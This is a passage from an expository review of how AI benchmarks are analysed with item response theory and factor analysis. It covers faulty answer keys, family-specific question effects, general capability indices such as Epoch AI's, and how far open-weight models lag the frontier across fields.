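Questions with zero or negative discrimination are still a problem for the standard model. They could mean that models do not share a difficulty ranking, but they also have more ordinary explanations.

### Wrong answer keys, guessing and small samples

If the answer key is wrong, abler models lose points for giving the right answer. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this effect to look for errors in seven benchmarks, with answers from 114 models. Their version of IRT gives each question a floor c, for lucky guesses, and a ceiling d, the success rate of an arbitrarily able model:

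P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b)).

The curve rises with ability if its ceiling is 1 and falls if its ceiling is 0. Land and Bikel fitted both curves to each of about 19,000 questions and flagged the 874 for which the falling curve fitted better. Of the flagged questions, 81% had a wrong answer key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others. Among the 200 flagged most strongly, 95% had a wrong key. Some of the errors were copied into newer benchmarks from older ones, such as GSM8K.

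The check was not fully independent, because GPT-5.4 assessed whether an answer key was wrong by combining the responses of several strong models. Disagreement between strong models and the key could therefore both flag a question and confirm the error. But Land and Bikel also inspected flagged questions by hand and found recognizable causes, such as duplicate answer options. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, also found that many questions with low discrimination had wrong labels. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives examples from MMLU on which some otherwise strong models did worse.

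Wrong answer keys probably explain most of the strongly negative correlations, but not all of the weak ones. In Land and Bikel's data, success on about 2,900 questions had a correlation of 0.2 or less with a model's accuracy on similar questions. Their error rates imply that roughly 1,260 questions in total are faulty. Even if all of these were among the 2,900, more than half of the 2,900 would have correct keys.

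Some sound questions are too hard for the models that took them. When every model is guessing, success does not rise with ability and discrimination is zero. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) fitted each MMLU subject separately, using records of more than 6,500 models. Discrimination was zero for 121 of 270 questions in high school mathematics, but for only 5 of 193 in high school government and politics. The remaining mathematics questions were also much harder, with a median difficulty 2.3 standard deviations above the average model's ability, compared with 0.9 below it for government. Questions with zero discrimination for this reason cannot be evidence against a common order, because the models have not yet acquired whatever the questions test.

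With fewer models, chance alone can make a question's estimated discrimination negative. If a question of medium difficulty has a true discrimination of 0.2, an estimate from 112 independent models of known ability would be negative about one time in seven. If the true value were 1, this would almost never happen. Many models in public collections share a base model, so the number of independent models is smaller than the total and the estimation errors are larger.

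Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this instability. They split their models into two halves, chose the 25 most discriminating questions using one half, and re-estimated those questions' discrimination using the other. On average, the questions kept only 28% of their discrimination on the AdvBench benchmark and 38% on HarmBench. When they added mild statistical assumptions that discourage extreme values, the figures rose to 68% and 76%. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six real benchmarks. They found that the fast methods needed for large benchmarks can give unreliable results when there are few models or their abilities are unevenly spread.

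Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, estimated difficulties for benchmarks in mathematics, science and other fields from just 12 models, with up to 32 attempts per question. The estimates stayed stable when they left out one model at a time. Repeated attempts measure those 12 models precisely, but they reveal little about whether the same questions would be hard for a model from another family.

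Answer format can also favour some models over others. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, studied 1,348 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult part of BIG-Bench. Two variants of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model differed by only four correct answers out of 250 on a task about humorous misspellings of names. Yet one was about 30 percentage points better when the correct option was A, and the other was about 35 points better when it was C. The variants share a base model, so model family cannot explain this difference. In other tests, Luo and colleagues found that such patterns were stronger when they scored the option's letter than when they scored its text.

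None of these explanations proves that a single ranking is correct, but some results suggest that difficulty carries over between families. Hofmann and colleagues estimated question parameters from 102 finished models, then used them to choose and weight questions for checkpoints of six other models, including Amber, two OLMo models and two Pythias. The 102 did not include those six models or their close relatives. With ten questions per benchmark, the rank correlation between training progress and estimated ability was 0.76, compared with 0.48 for an earlier method of choosing questions. This would be hard to achieve if a question's difficulty for one set of families were unrelated to its difficulty for another. A separate scale for each benchmark worked better than one scale for all six benchmarks, which suggests that the common ranking holds better within one kind of test than across several.

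### Tests for differential functioning between families

Very few studies have tested for differential item functioning with model family as the group. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) compare their work with the eight closest studies they found. Only one of those, a Stanford course project on Llama and Qwen models, had fully estimated family effects after adjusting for ability.

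Zheng and Yang studied five model families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) on five benchmarks. They first estimated the models' abilities without using the family labels, then measured how far each family's success on each question departed from what those abilities predicted. Because many public models are adapted from the same few originals, they split the models' uploaders into two halves and made separate estimates for each half.

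They then rescored the models on only the questions with the smallest family effects, about half of each benchmark. For comparison, they drew random sets with the same number of questions and a similar mix of topics and difficulty. A "near tie" in the table is a pair of models from different families whose original scores were within one percentage point of each other.

| Benchmark | Correlation of family effects between the halves | Near ties reversed, small family effects | Near ties reversed, random questions |
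|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.41 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.59 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 0.50 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.31 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 0.47 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

The positive correlations are the best evidence that family effects exist, because the same families tended to do unexpectedly well on the same questions in both halves. Yet the effects hardly changed the overall ranking of models, reversing only 2.5% to 4.2% of all comparisons between families. No family consistently came out ahead, since each gained on at least one benchmark and lost on at least one other. On four of the benchmarks, near ties between models of the same family also reversed more often than with random questions, so part of the effect is unrelated to family.

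This study examines how models rank, and it does not establish how often a family effect changes which of two questions a family learns first. The adjustment for ability may also hide relevant differences. Zheng and Yang used between 8 and 128 dimensions of ability, depending on the benchmark. If one family were generally better at mathematics, those dimensions could account for its advantage, and the mathematics questions would show no family effect even though the family would acquire mathematics earlier than its overall score suggests.

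The choice between one overall score and several can change how many differences appear between model families. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) compared 21 models from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic on 398 HarmBench prompts, which ask for harmful or copyrighted material. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated tendency to refuse, then checked whether one company's models passed a prompt more often than the other's within the same band. When they matched models on a single overall score, 13 prompts showed a difference. When they matched models separately on direct requests, requests embedded in longer text, and requests for copyrighted material, only one prompt did.

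For a test designer, the drop from 13 to one suggests that the single score mixed several traits. It is weaker evidence for a common order, since two companies' models could still pass the three kinds of prompt in different sequences. Refusal is also not a capability in the usual sense, and with 32 models the study could detect only large differences.

*RankLLM* (2026) reports that only 246 of 35,550 questions answered by 30 models had an estimated difficulty that came almost entirely from one family's failures. A question can be much harder for one family and still not be among the 246, because a few failures by models from other families are enough to exclude it.

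A more direct approach is to rank the same questions by difficulty for each model and compare the rankings. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) did this with seven models and 58 word puzzles, and found an average correlation of 0.46. Claude Haiku and GPT-5 mini, which come from different companies but performed about equally well, agreed most closely. Small and large Qwen models agreed only modestly. Some of this disagreement could arise even if all seven models shared the same question parameters, because the curves of two puzzles can cross at an ability level between those of a small and a large model, which reverses the puzzles' difficulty order.

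*LLM Complexity* (2026) ranked mathematics problems by how demanding they were for a model to work through, rather than by whether it solved them. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models had a correlation of 0.65 with each other, but only 0.35 to 0.42 with two of Nvidia's Nemotron models. The paper concludes that agreement is generally higher within a family. Yet the Nemotron models had correlations of 0.62 and 0.66 with Alibaba's Qwen, so models from different developers can agree on which problems are demanding about as closely as two models from the same developer.

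## How well one general score predicts performance across labs

A few of the scores that developers publish for a model on whole benchmarks usually predict the rest fairly well, whoever made the model. If a single number could predict every score, all families would pass the benchmarks in the same order. However, most studies measure how well a general score ranks models, and a score can do that without predicting the order in which capabilities emerge.

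### Principal component analysis

Suppose we have scores for 20 models on five benchmarks. Principal component analysis first rescales the scores so that every benchmark has the same mean and spread. It then finds the weighted sum of the five scores that varies most between models, called the first component. Its share of the variance is the proportion of the total variation between models that it accounts for. The second component accounts for as much as possible of what remains, and so on. When every benchmark has a positive weight in the first component, researchers often call it a general factor. Factor analysis is a related method that sets aside the variation unique to each benchmark and explains only the variation that benchmarks share.

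If every pair of p benchmarks has a correlation of r, the first component's share is

(1 + (p − 1)r)/p.

Five benchmarks that all correlate with each other at 0.8 give a share of 84%, and five unrelated benchmarks give 20%. The share is therefore nearly another way of reporting the average correlation. It does not measure agreement on order, as the invented scores below show. These scores follow the two-parameter formula from item response theory, with a discrimination of 2 and difficulties of −2 and 2.

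| Model's ability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 12% | 0% |
| −1 | 88% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 99.8% | 12% |
| 3 | 100% | 88% |

Ability alone determines both scores, and every model does better on the easy benchmark than on the hard one. Yet the two benchmarks correlate at only 0.47, and the first component explains 73% of the variance. Weak models differ mainly on the easy benchmark and strong models mainly on the hard one, so a linear method needs a second component to describe the scores. A second component can therefore appear even if every family follows the same order.

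### Observational scaling laws

Model families improve by different amounts with the same compute, so Ruan and colleagues introduced a way to compare them using components extracted from benchmark scores. They analyzed the scores of 77 base models from 21 families, including some trained mainly on code, on eight benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and similar abilities. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. The researchers interpreted these three as general capability, reasoning and programming.

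Their observational scaling law has two steps. For a model in family f trained with compute C, the list of component values S is

S = θ_f log C + ν_f.

The model's score on a task then follows from

σ⁻¹(score) = β·S + α,

where σ⁻¹ converts a score into log-odds. The coefficients β and α belong to the task and are the same for every family. Only θ and ν depend on the family, and they describe how efficiently it turns compute into each component. Within families that kept their training recipe fixed, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9.

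These equations would imply the same order for all families if they had only one component, but they have three, so the order can differ. Suppose a history task requires a general capability of 2, while a coding task requires general and programming capability to add up to 3. In one family, programming capability rises a fifth as fast as general capability, so its models pass the history task when general capability reaches 2 and the coding task when it reaches 2.5. In a family trained on more code, the two rise at the same rate, so its models pass the coding task at 1.5 and the history task at 2. Both families fit the equations exactly, but they pass the tasks in opposite orders.

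The method's strongest support comes from its predictions about tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. The four main examples were three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to 47 models that had used no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then predicted the scores of the other 30. For the arithmetic tasks, too many of the weaker models were already nearly perfect, so the researchers lowered the cutoff to a quarter of that compute and removed GSM8K from the benchmarks. The components predicted the stronger models' scores much better than compute did. The curves that the researchers published in May 2024 also remained accurate for 20 newer models they collected that September.

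Such predictions would fail if families reached these tasks at unrelated points on the shared scale. There is less evidence for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Ruan and colleagues predicted the performance of strong models from weaker ones on two agent benchmarks, but they held out only GPT-4 and Claude 2 to test the predictions on one benchmark, and only GPT-4 on the other.

### Later tests with more models

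*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford thesis, reports a much larger test, using 4,395 open models and 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard. One factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and models with more parameters tended to score higher on it. Kearns then controlled for size to examine whether this factor is a capability or merely reflects model size. The average correlation between question groups fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few correlations became slightly negative.

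Kearns then adjusted the scores for guessing, converted them to log-odds, and fitted a model in which size influences several capabilities. This produced three factors instead of one dominant factor, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concludes that the single general factor was an illusion created by size. However, a version with the same conversion but no information about size produced almost the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor therefore seems to have split because of the conversion to log-odds rather than the control for size.

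The three factors also rose one after another as models grew. The first mostly covered counting and reading simple formulas, the second covered sarcasm and judgements about causes, and the third covered tracking objects through several steps. This order of emergence is an average over all the models, and Kearns did not compare it between families.

To compare the two methods, Kearns held out one group of questions at a time, fitted each method to the weakest 80% of scores on that group, and predicted the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the thesis's model and 1.47 for observational scaling laws, but the difference was far from significant (p = 0.64). Model size alone did much worse, with an error of 3.56. The test therefore supports using shared capability scores rather than size alone, but it doesn't show which way of extracting those scores is better. *A Latent Variable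 Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes another method, which explicitly accounts for differences between families and for features specific to each benchmark.

Recent commercial models' scores are also predictable. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering only 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two numbers per model explained over 90% of the variation on the benchmarks that models had in common. The study then predicted scores for 27 models as if each had just been released, using only data from before the release and five of the new model's own scores. Half of the predictions were within 4.83 percentage points of the published score. They could hardly be much more accurate, since different test software alone can shift a score by more than five points.

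We can therefore predict a lot about a family's other scores from its scores on five benchmarks. But this method worked best with two numbers per model, and the second number allows reversals like the one in the history and code example.

### The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, reduces capability to one dimension. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

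score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope of its curve. This is the two-parameter formula applied to whole benchmarks instead of questions.

Models tested on more than one benchmark link those benchmarks. Suppose benchmark A has difficulty 0 and all slopes are 1. A model that scores 73% on A has capability 1. If it scores 50% on benchmark B, then B has difficulty 1. A second model that was never tested on A but scores 73% on B must have capability 2, so it should score 88% on A. In practice the links are inconsistent, so the researchers find the values of C, D and α that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones overall. They fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, difficulty 0 and slope 1.

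The analysis used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Each model had scores on at least four of the benchmarks.

As with shared question parameters, sorting the benchmarks by D gives the order in which every family should reach 50% on them. For example, the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of advanced mathematics problems, has a much higher fitted difficulty than a test of visual physics, so every family should reach 50% on the physics test first. The order is least certain among the newest and hardest benchmarks. Few models had done well on those, and the researchers think the fit probably overestimates their difficulty.

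The formula fits well, with a mean R² of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The capability scores also predict time horizons, which were not part of the fitted data. The research group METR calculates these by measuring how long people need for tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. The capability scores explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks.

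Some of the errors follow a pattern by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests how well models can tell where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers call this weak evidence that the companies optimize for different abilities.

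An error of this kind can change the order, depending on the benchmark's slope and how close its neighbours are in difficulty. Suppose a family scores 65% where the formula predicts 50%. The difference in log-odds is 0.62, so on a benchmark with a slope of 2, the family performs as if it were 0.31 capability units more capable. The leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so this is a lead of almost seven months. The family could pass the benchmark before others that are up to 0.31 units easier, but it would still pass it after a benchmark that is a full unit easier.

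Epoch AI warns that its index, which uses this formula, can give a low score to a highly specialized model that is very capable in its own field. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

### Why later models raise every correlation

Epoch AI justifies a single index by the agreement between benchmarks. Across pairs of 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common, and with five models only a perfect rank correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level. Correlations between the index and individual benchmarks had a median of 0.90 and ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, but these are partly circular because the index is calculated from the same benchmarks.

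A more serious objection is that developers improve everything at once. A model from 2025 beats a model from 2019 at both poetry and programming, so the two abilities correlate strongly across those years even if they are otherwise unrelated. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem. Its data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark.

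Adding older models to a sample raises the correlation between benchmarks without making the order in which any family gains capabilities more predictable. Suppose each model's result on a benchmark is its general ability plus a deviation specific to that model and benchmark, and the deviations have a standard deviation of 1. If general ability has a standard deviation of 3 because the models span six years, two benchmarks will have a correlation of 0.90. Among models released within a few months of each other, general ability might have a standard deviation of only 1, and the correlation would be 0.50. The deviations are just as large in both cases, and they determine whether two families pass two benchmarks in opposite orders.

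The same problem weakens apparent confirmations of the index. *Messier* (2026) fitted the Rasch model to separate data on AI agents and found a rank correlation of 0.84 with Epoch AI's ordering of 74 models. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) calculated its own capability score and found a correlation of 0.93 with the index over 504 models. But that score also correlated at 0.88 with release date, and the paper notes that "almost any competent capability measure would pass these checks". Both papers compared the order of models, not of benchmarks.

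The general factor reflects more than release date, however. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested this with scores published by the company Artificial Analysis up to July 2026. The main sample covered 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work or the use of software tools. Zhu predicted the scores on each of these four in turn. Release timing and scale explained 46% of the variance, whereas the plain average of the other eleven benchmarks explained 77%. Using three factors instead of one average raised this only to 81%, and the improvement disappeared with some prediction methods.

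Zhu also adjusted every score for release date. The first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the change ran from a fall of 32.7 points to a rise of 5.3. Zhu still found only one factor using the standard statistical test. As Zhu notes, the adjustment removes real progress along with any coincidence of timing, so 59.6% is not a purer measure of how closely abilities are linked.

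The first factor's exact share means little by itself, because it also depends heavily on how researchers treat the scores. Converting scores to log-odds broke up Kearns's dominant factor but raised the first factor's share in Zhu's data to 91.8%.

### Whether reasoning models weakened the general factor

Even if one factor dominated in the past, it may not in the future. Krakauer (2026) argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the general factor peaked by early 2024 and then weakened as developers specialized. Across 19 models from several companies, the first component explained 90% of the variance on five benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, the programming test HumanEval and the science test GPQA Diamond). In tests of human intelligence, it typically explains 40% to 60%. Release date alone explained between 47% and 72% of the variance on each benchmark. After Krakauer removed the trend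 over time, the first component still explained 77%, and all the correlations remained positive.

Krakauer then divided the models by period and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks, leaving out GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
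| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period includes OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which reason at length before they answer. It has only four models, too few to support any conclusion about the drop to 64%. Even if the scores on four benchmarks were unrelated and normally distributed, the first component would explain about 60% of the variance in a sample of four models, because a straight line can pass close to so few points. With three models it would explain about 72%. The figures for the first and last periods are therefore close to what chance would produce. Krakauer acknowledges that the last period is too small for a significance test and calls its second factor descriptive.

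The two middle periods support stronger conclusions. When the scores were shuffled at random, the first component explained less than 61% of the variance in 95% of samples for eight models, and less than 64% for seven. The observed shares were 92% and 80%, so a general factor clearly existed in both periods. The evidence on whether it declined is much weaker. The average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.90 to 0.73, but a single correlation of 0.73 across seven models has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.96.

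Krakauer argues that release dates cannot explain the decline because the models within each period are only months apart. But the earlier period lasted 13 months and the later one about six. Less general progress happens in a shorter period to raise the correlations, so they should decline somewhat even if the links between abilities did not change. Older benchmarks also distinguish less between models as scores approach 100%.

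Removing the first component left two pairs of benchmarks that still rose together: MATH with GPQA Diamond, and GSM8K with HumanEval. Correlations between benchmarks from different pairs were mostly negative, as low as −0.80 for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. Krakauer concludes that models gain one kind of ability partly at the expense of another. However, when five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in a component, removing it makes the remaining correlations average about −0.25 for any set of models, and the observed average was −0.24.

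The pairing may also reflect the tests' difficulty rather than the kinds of skill they measure. GSM8K and HumanEval were the easier tests, and many models in the sample were approaching the maximum score on them while scores on MATH and GPQA Diamond still had room to rise. Models that all follow the same order would produce a second component like this, as in the example with one easy and one hard benchmark.

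A direct test would be to fit the Rosetta Stone formula separately to each developer's models and compare the resulting difficulty rankings, without using variance shares. The obstacle is a shortage of scores. In the original data, each model had scores on about seven of the 38 benchmarks, so for a developer with 20 models, the fit would have to estimate nearly 100 unknown values from about 150 scores.

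## Where model families depart from the common order

There are too few scores to estimate a separate difficulty ranking for each developer, but some departures from a common ranking can be detected with less data. One company's models may do consistently better in a field than their general score predicts, and a family may trail the leaders by more in one field than in another.

### How specialization reverses an order

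Suppose each model has a general ability g and each family has a fixed specialization s. A model passes benchmark 1 when g + 0.4s reaches 0, and benchmark 2 when g − 0.4s reaches 0.2. A positive s therefore helps on benchmark 1 and hurts on benchmark 2.

| Family's specialization | General ability needed for benchmark 1 | General ability needed for benchmark 2 | Passed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | Benchmark 1 |
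| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | Benchmark 1 |
| −1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | Benchmark 2 |

The order reverses for any family with s below −0.25. If benchmark 2 were much harder, so that g − 0.4s had to reach 2 instead of 0.2, the order would reverse only for families with s below −2.5. If specializations follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, two families picked at random would have different orders 48% of the time with the original benchmark 2, and 1% of the time with the harder one.

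A model family's specialization mostly reorders tasks that are close in difficulty, and only when it helps with one task more than the other. Two coding benchmarks that benefit equally will keep their order, however strong the specialization is.

### The profile of Claude models

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a second dimension in the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It covers benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The first principal component explains about half the variance and has only positive weights, so it represents general capability. These are the largest weights in the second component.

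| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | Understanding videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicting simple physics from pictures | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

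From this component's weights, the analyst inferred that a high value describes a model that is good at multi-step agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague recognized this profile as Claude's. The five models with the highest values are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five with the lowest values all come from OpenAI and include both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, so the component does not simply separate strong models from weak ones. The method did not use developers' names, which makes the sorting by company more persuasive.

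Still, the second component barely exceeds what Epoch AI found in random data of the same shape. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores using the five most similar models, many of which probably came from the same company. This could make each company's profile look more uniform than it is. Removing a general factor automatically makes some of the remaining values negative, as it did in Krakauer's data, so the negative weights don't show that Anthropic gave up mathematics to gain agentic skill.

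A follow-up from May, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), checks the pattern with a separate score for each field. Epoch AI calculates a mathematics score by keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimating a model's capability from its mathematics results alone. In an example from Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well in mathematics as one would expect of a model with a general score of 160. Most generations of Claude, including recent ones, score higher in software engineering than in general. They have scored lower in mathematics, but that gap may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are within one point of their general scores.

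Epoch AI also reported in May that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had trailed the leaders by an average of eight points, or about four months. At that rate, the one-point mathematics shortfall of the latest of these Claude models equals about two weeks of progress, so it could only reorder benchmarks that were nearly tied.

Epoch AI scales its scores for separate fields so that every field rises at the same overall pace. The scores therefore can't show whether models in general acquire software skills faster than mathematical ones, though they can show that Claude does better at software than its general level predicts.

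### Four abilities instead of one

A Bayesian version of the index from September 2026 assigns each model four abilities. Each benchmark has a difficulty and four nonnegative weights, and a model does well when the weighted sum of its abilities exceeds the difficulty, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one. Each ability is named after the benchmarks that depend most purely on it.

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it |
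|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT, which are abstract or visual puzzles |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Hazardous biology and chemistry (WMDP), GPQA, FrontierMath |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-bench Pro and other long tasks |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other older tests |

The researchers compared the four-axis version with a single-axis version by checking how well each predicted scores left out of the fit. The four-axis version predicted them much better, with a total log probability about 1,000 higher (standard error 33). This is strong evidence against a single axis for these data.

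However, the data included nine groups of people as well as AI models, and a single axis was bound to do badly on tests that people find easy and models find hard. The researchers also treated each reasoning setting of a model as a separate test-taker, so when they left out one score, a near-copy of the same model often remained in the data. This may have helped the more flexible version more. Neither effect is evidence of differences between model families.

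The data are also sparse. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and the average test-taker has about six. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the fit produced two different sets of axes. The researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and that each release in a family probably improves on the one before. These assumptions improved the predictions, and all ten runs then produced the same axes. But the runs still differed in where they placed the human groups. The best models had passed the average person on the fluid intelligence axis in six runs but not in the other four.

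The fourth axis may reflect when people used the benchmarks that define it, rather than an ability. Researchers last ran those benchmarks on models from mid-2024 or earlier.

Human scores show how much the order of difficulty can depend on who takes the tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested three leading models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and 46%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91% and 63%, and GPT-5.5 scored 96% and 79%. Human scores were in the opposite order. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in another field scored 22% on GPQA Diamond, which is below chance, while average test-takers scored 60% on ARC-AGI-2.

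At a threshold of 50%, DeepSeek's model has acquired the science but not the puzzles, while the reverse is true of a typical person. All three companies' models do better on the science test than on the puzzles, and people do better on the puzzles. Any order that model families share therefore holds for systems trained in similar ways. It does not follow from the tasks themselves, and a system trained very differently might not share it.

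### Do trailing families trail equally everywhere?

If a single ability determined all scores, a model would trail the leaders by the same number of months on every benchmark. Open-weight models offer a way to check this, because several groups have measured their lag behind the best closed models.

Unequal lags can reverse the order of two skills only if the leading family acquired them close together. Suppose the leading family acquires a cybersecurity skill in January and a mathematical skill in March. A second family trails by six and a half months in cybersecurity and three in mathematics, so it acquires the mathematical skill first, in June, and the cybersecurity skill in mid-July. If the leading family had acquired the mathematical skill in June instead, the second family would have followed in September, and the order would be the same. The lags differ by three and a half months,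 so they can reverse only skills that the leading family acquired less than three and a half months apart.

Those lags are close to two recent estimates. In October 2026, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, was level with the closed leaders of six to seven months earlier. In December, Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on overall scores. However, the two estimates cover different models and months, and Raschka used scores from Artificial Analysis instead of Epoch AI's index.

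Epoch AI's own overall lag of four months is a better comparison for its cybersecurity figure, and the two differ by two or three months. But the overall figure dates from May, and the cybersecurity index comes from a separate fit with 34 additional benchmarks, because the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks.

Official evaluations, which compare models using one method, show the opposite difference. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from the previous December. In cybersecurity it was level with Claude Opus 4.6, from February. It therefore trailed by about six months overall but only four in cybersecurity.

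The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model in two ways. One test used 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, such as finding a flaw or breaking a code. The other was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table combines the results in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* with those from CAISI.

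| Test | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| All fields (CAISI) | 8 months | 6 months |
| Cybersecurity (CAISI) | not reported | 4 months |
| Short cybersecurity tasks (AISI) | 5 months | 4 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | more than 7 months | just under 7 months |

Both models trailed by more on the long attack than on the short tasks, even though both test cybersecurity. In the attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats the attack results as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It also notes that a model may stall because it lacks a particular cybersecurity skill or can't sustain a long plan.

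Other evidence does not point to a general weakness at long tasks that would explain the difference. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on how long a task models can complete and finds a lag of 4.4 months, close to Epoch AI's overall figure. The lag may be longer for visual skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

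### How the choice of tests changes the lag

Lags can differ between benchmarks for reasons unrelated to the field being tested. *How far behind are open models?* compares eight private benchmarks with nine public ones. Open models were eight to ten months behind on the private benchmarks and four to six months behind on the public ones. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively, which would make the lag look shorter on public benchmarks.

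DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, was about as capable as models two months older on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, but it was eight months behind on the benchmarks that CAISI had committed to in advance, some of them private. This six-month difference for a single model is larger than any of the differences between fields above.

Averaging can also mislead. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) extended the trend in Artificial Analysis's overall index and predicted that open models' lag behind the frontier would reach zero on that date. When he measured the lag separately on 18 benchmarks, the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. On the predicted day, Raschka found the best open model about three months behind.

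The underlying scores show more clearly than the lags whether the order of tasks differs. CAISI tested the models in the table below on nine benchmarks, listed from hardest to easiest for Opus 4.6.

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security puzzles) | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 60% | 44% | 41% |
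| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 63% | 46% | no result |
| FrontierScience (olympiad science) | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| OTIS mock AIME (mathematics) | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| Stanford Math Tournament | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| Princeton competition (mathematics) | 95% | 96% | 93% |

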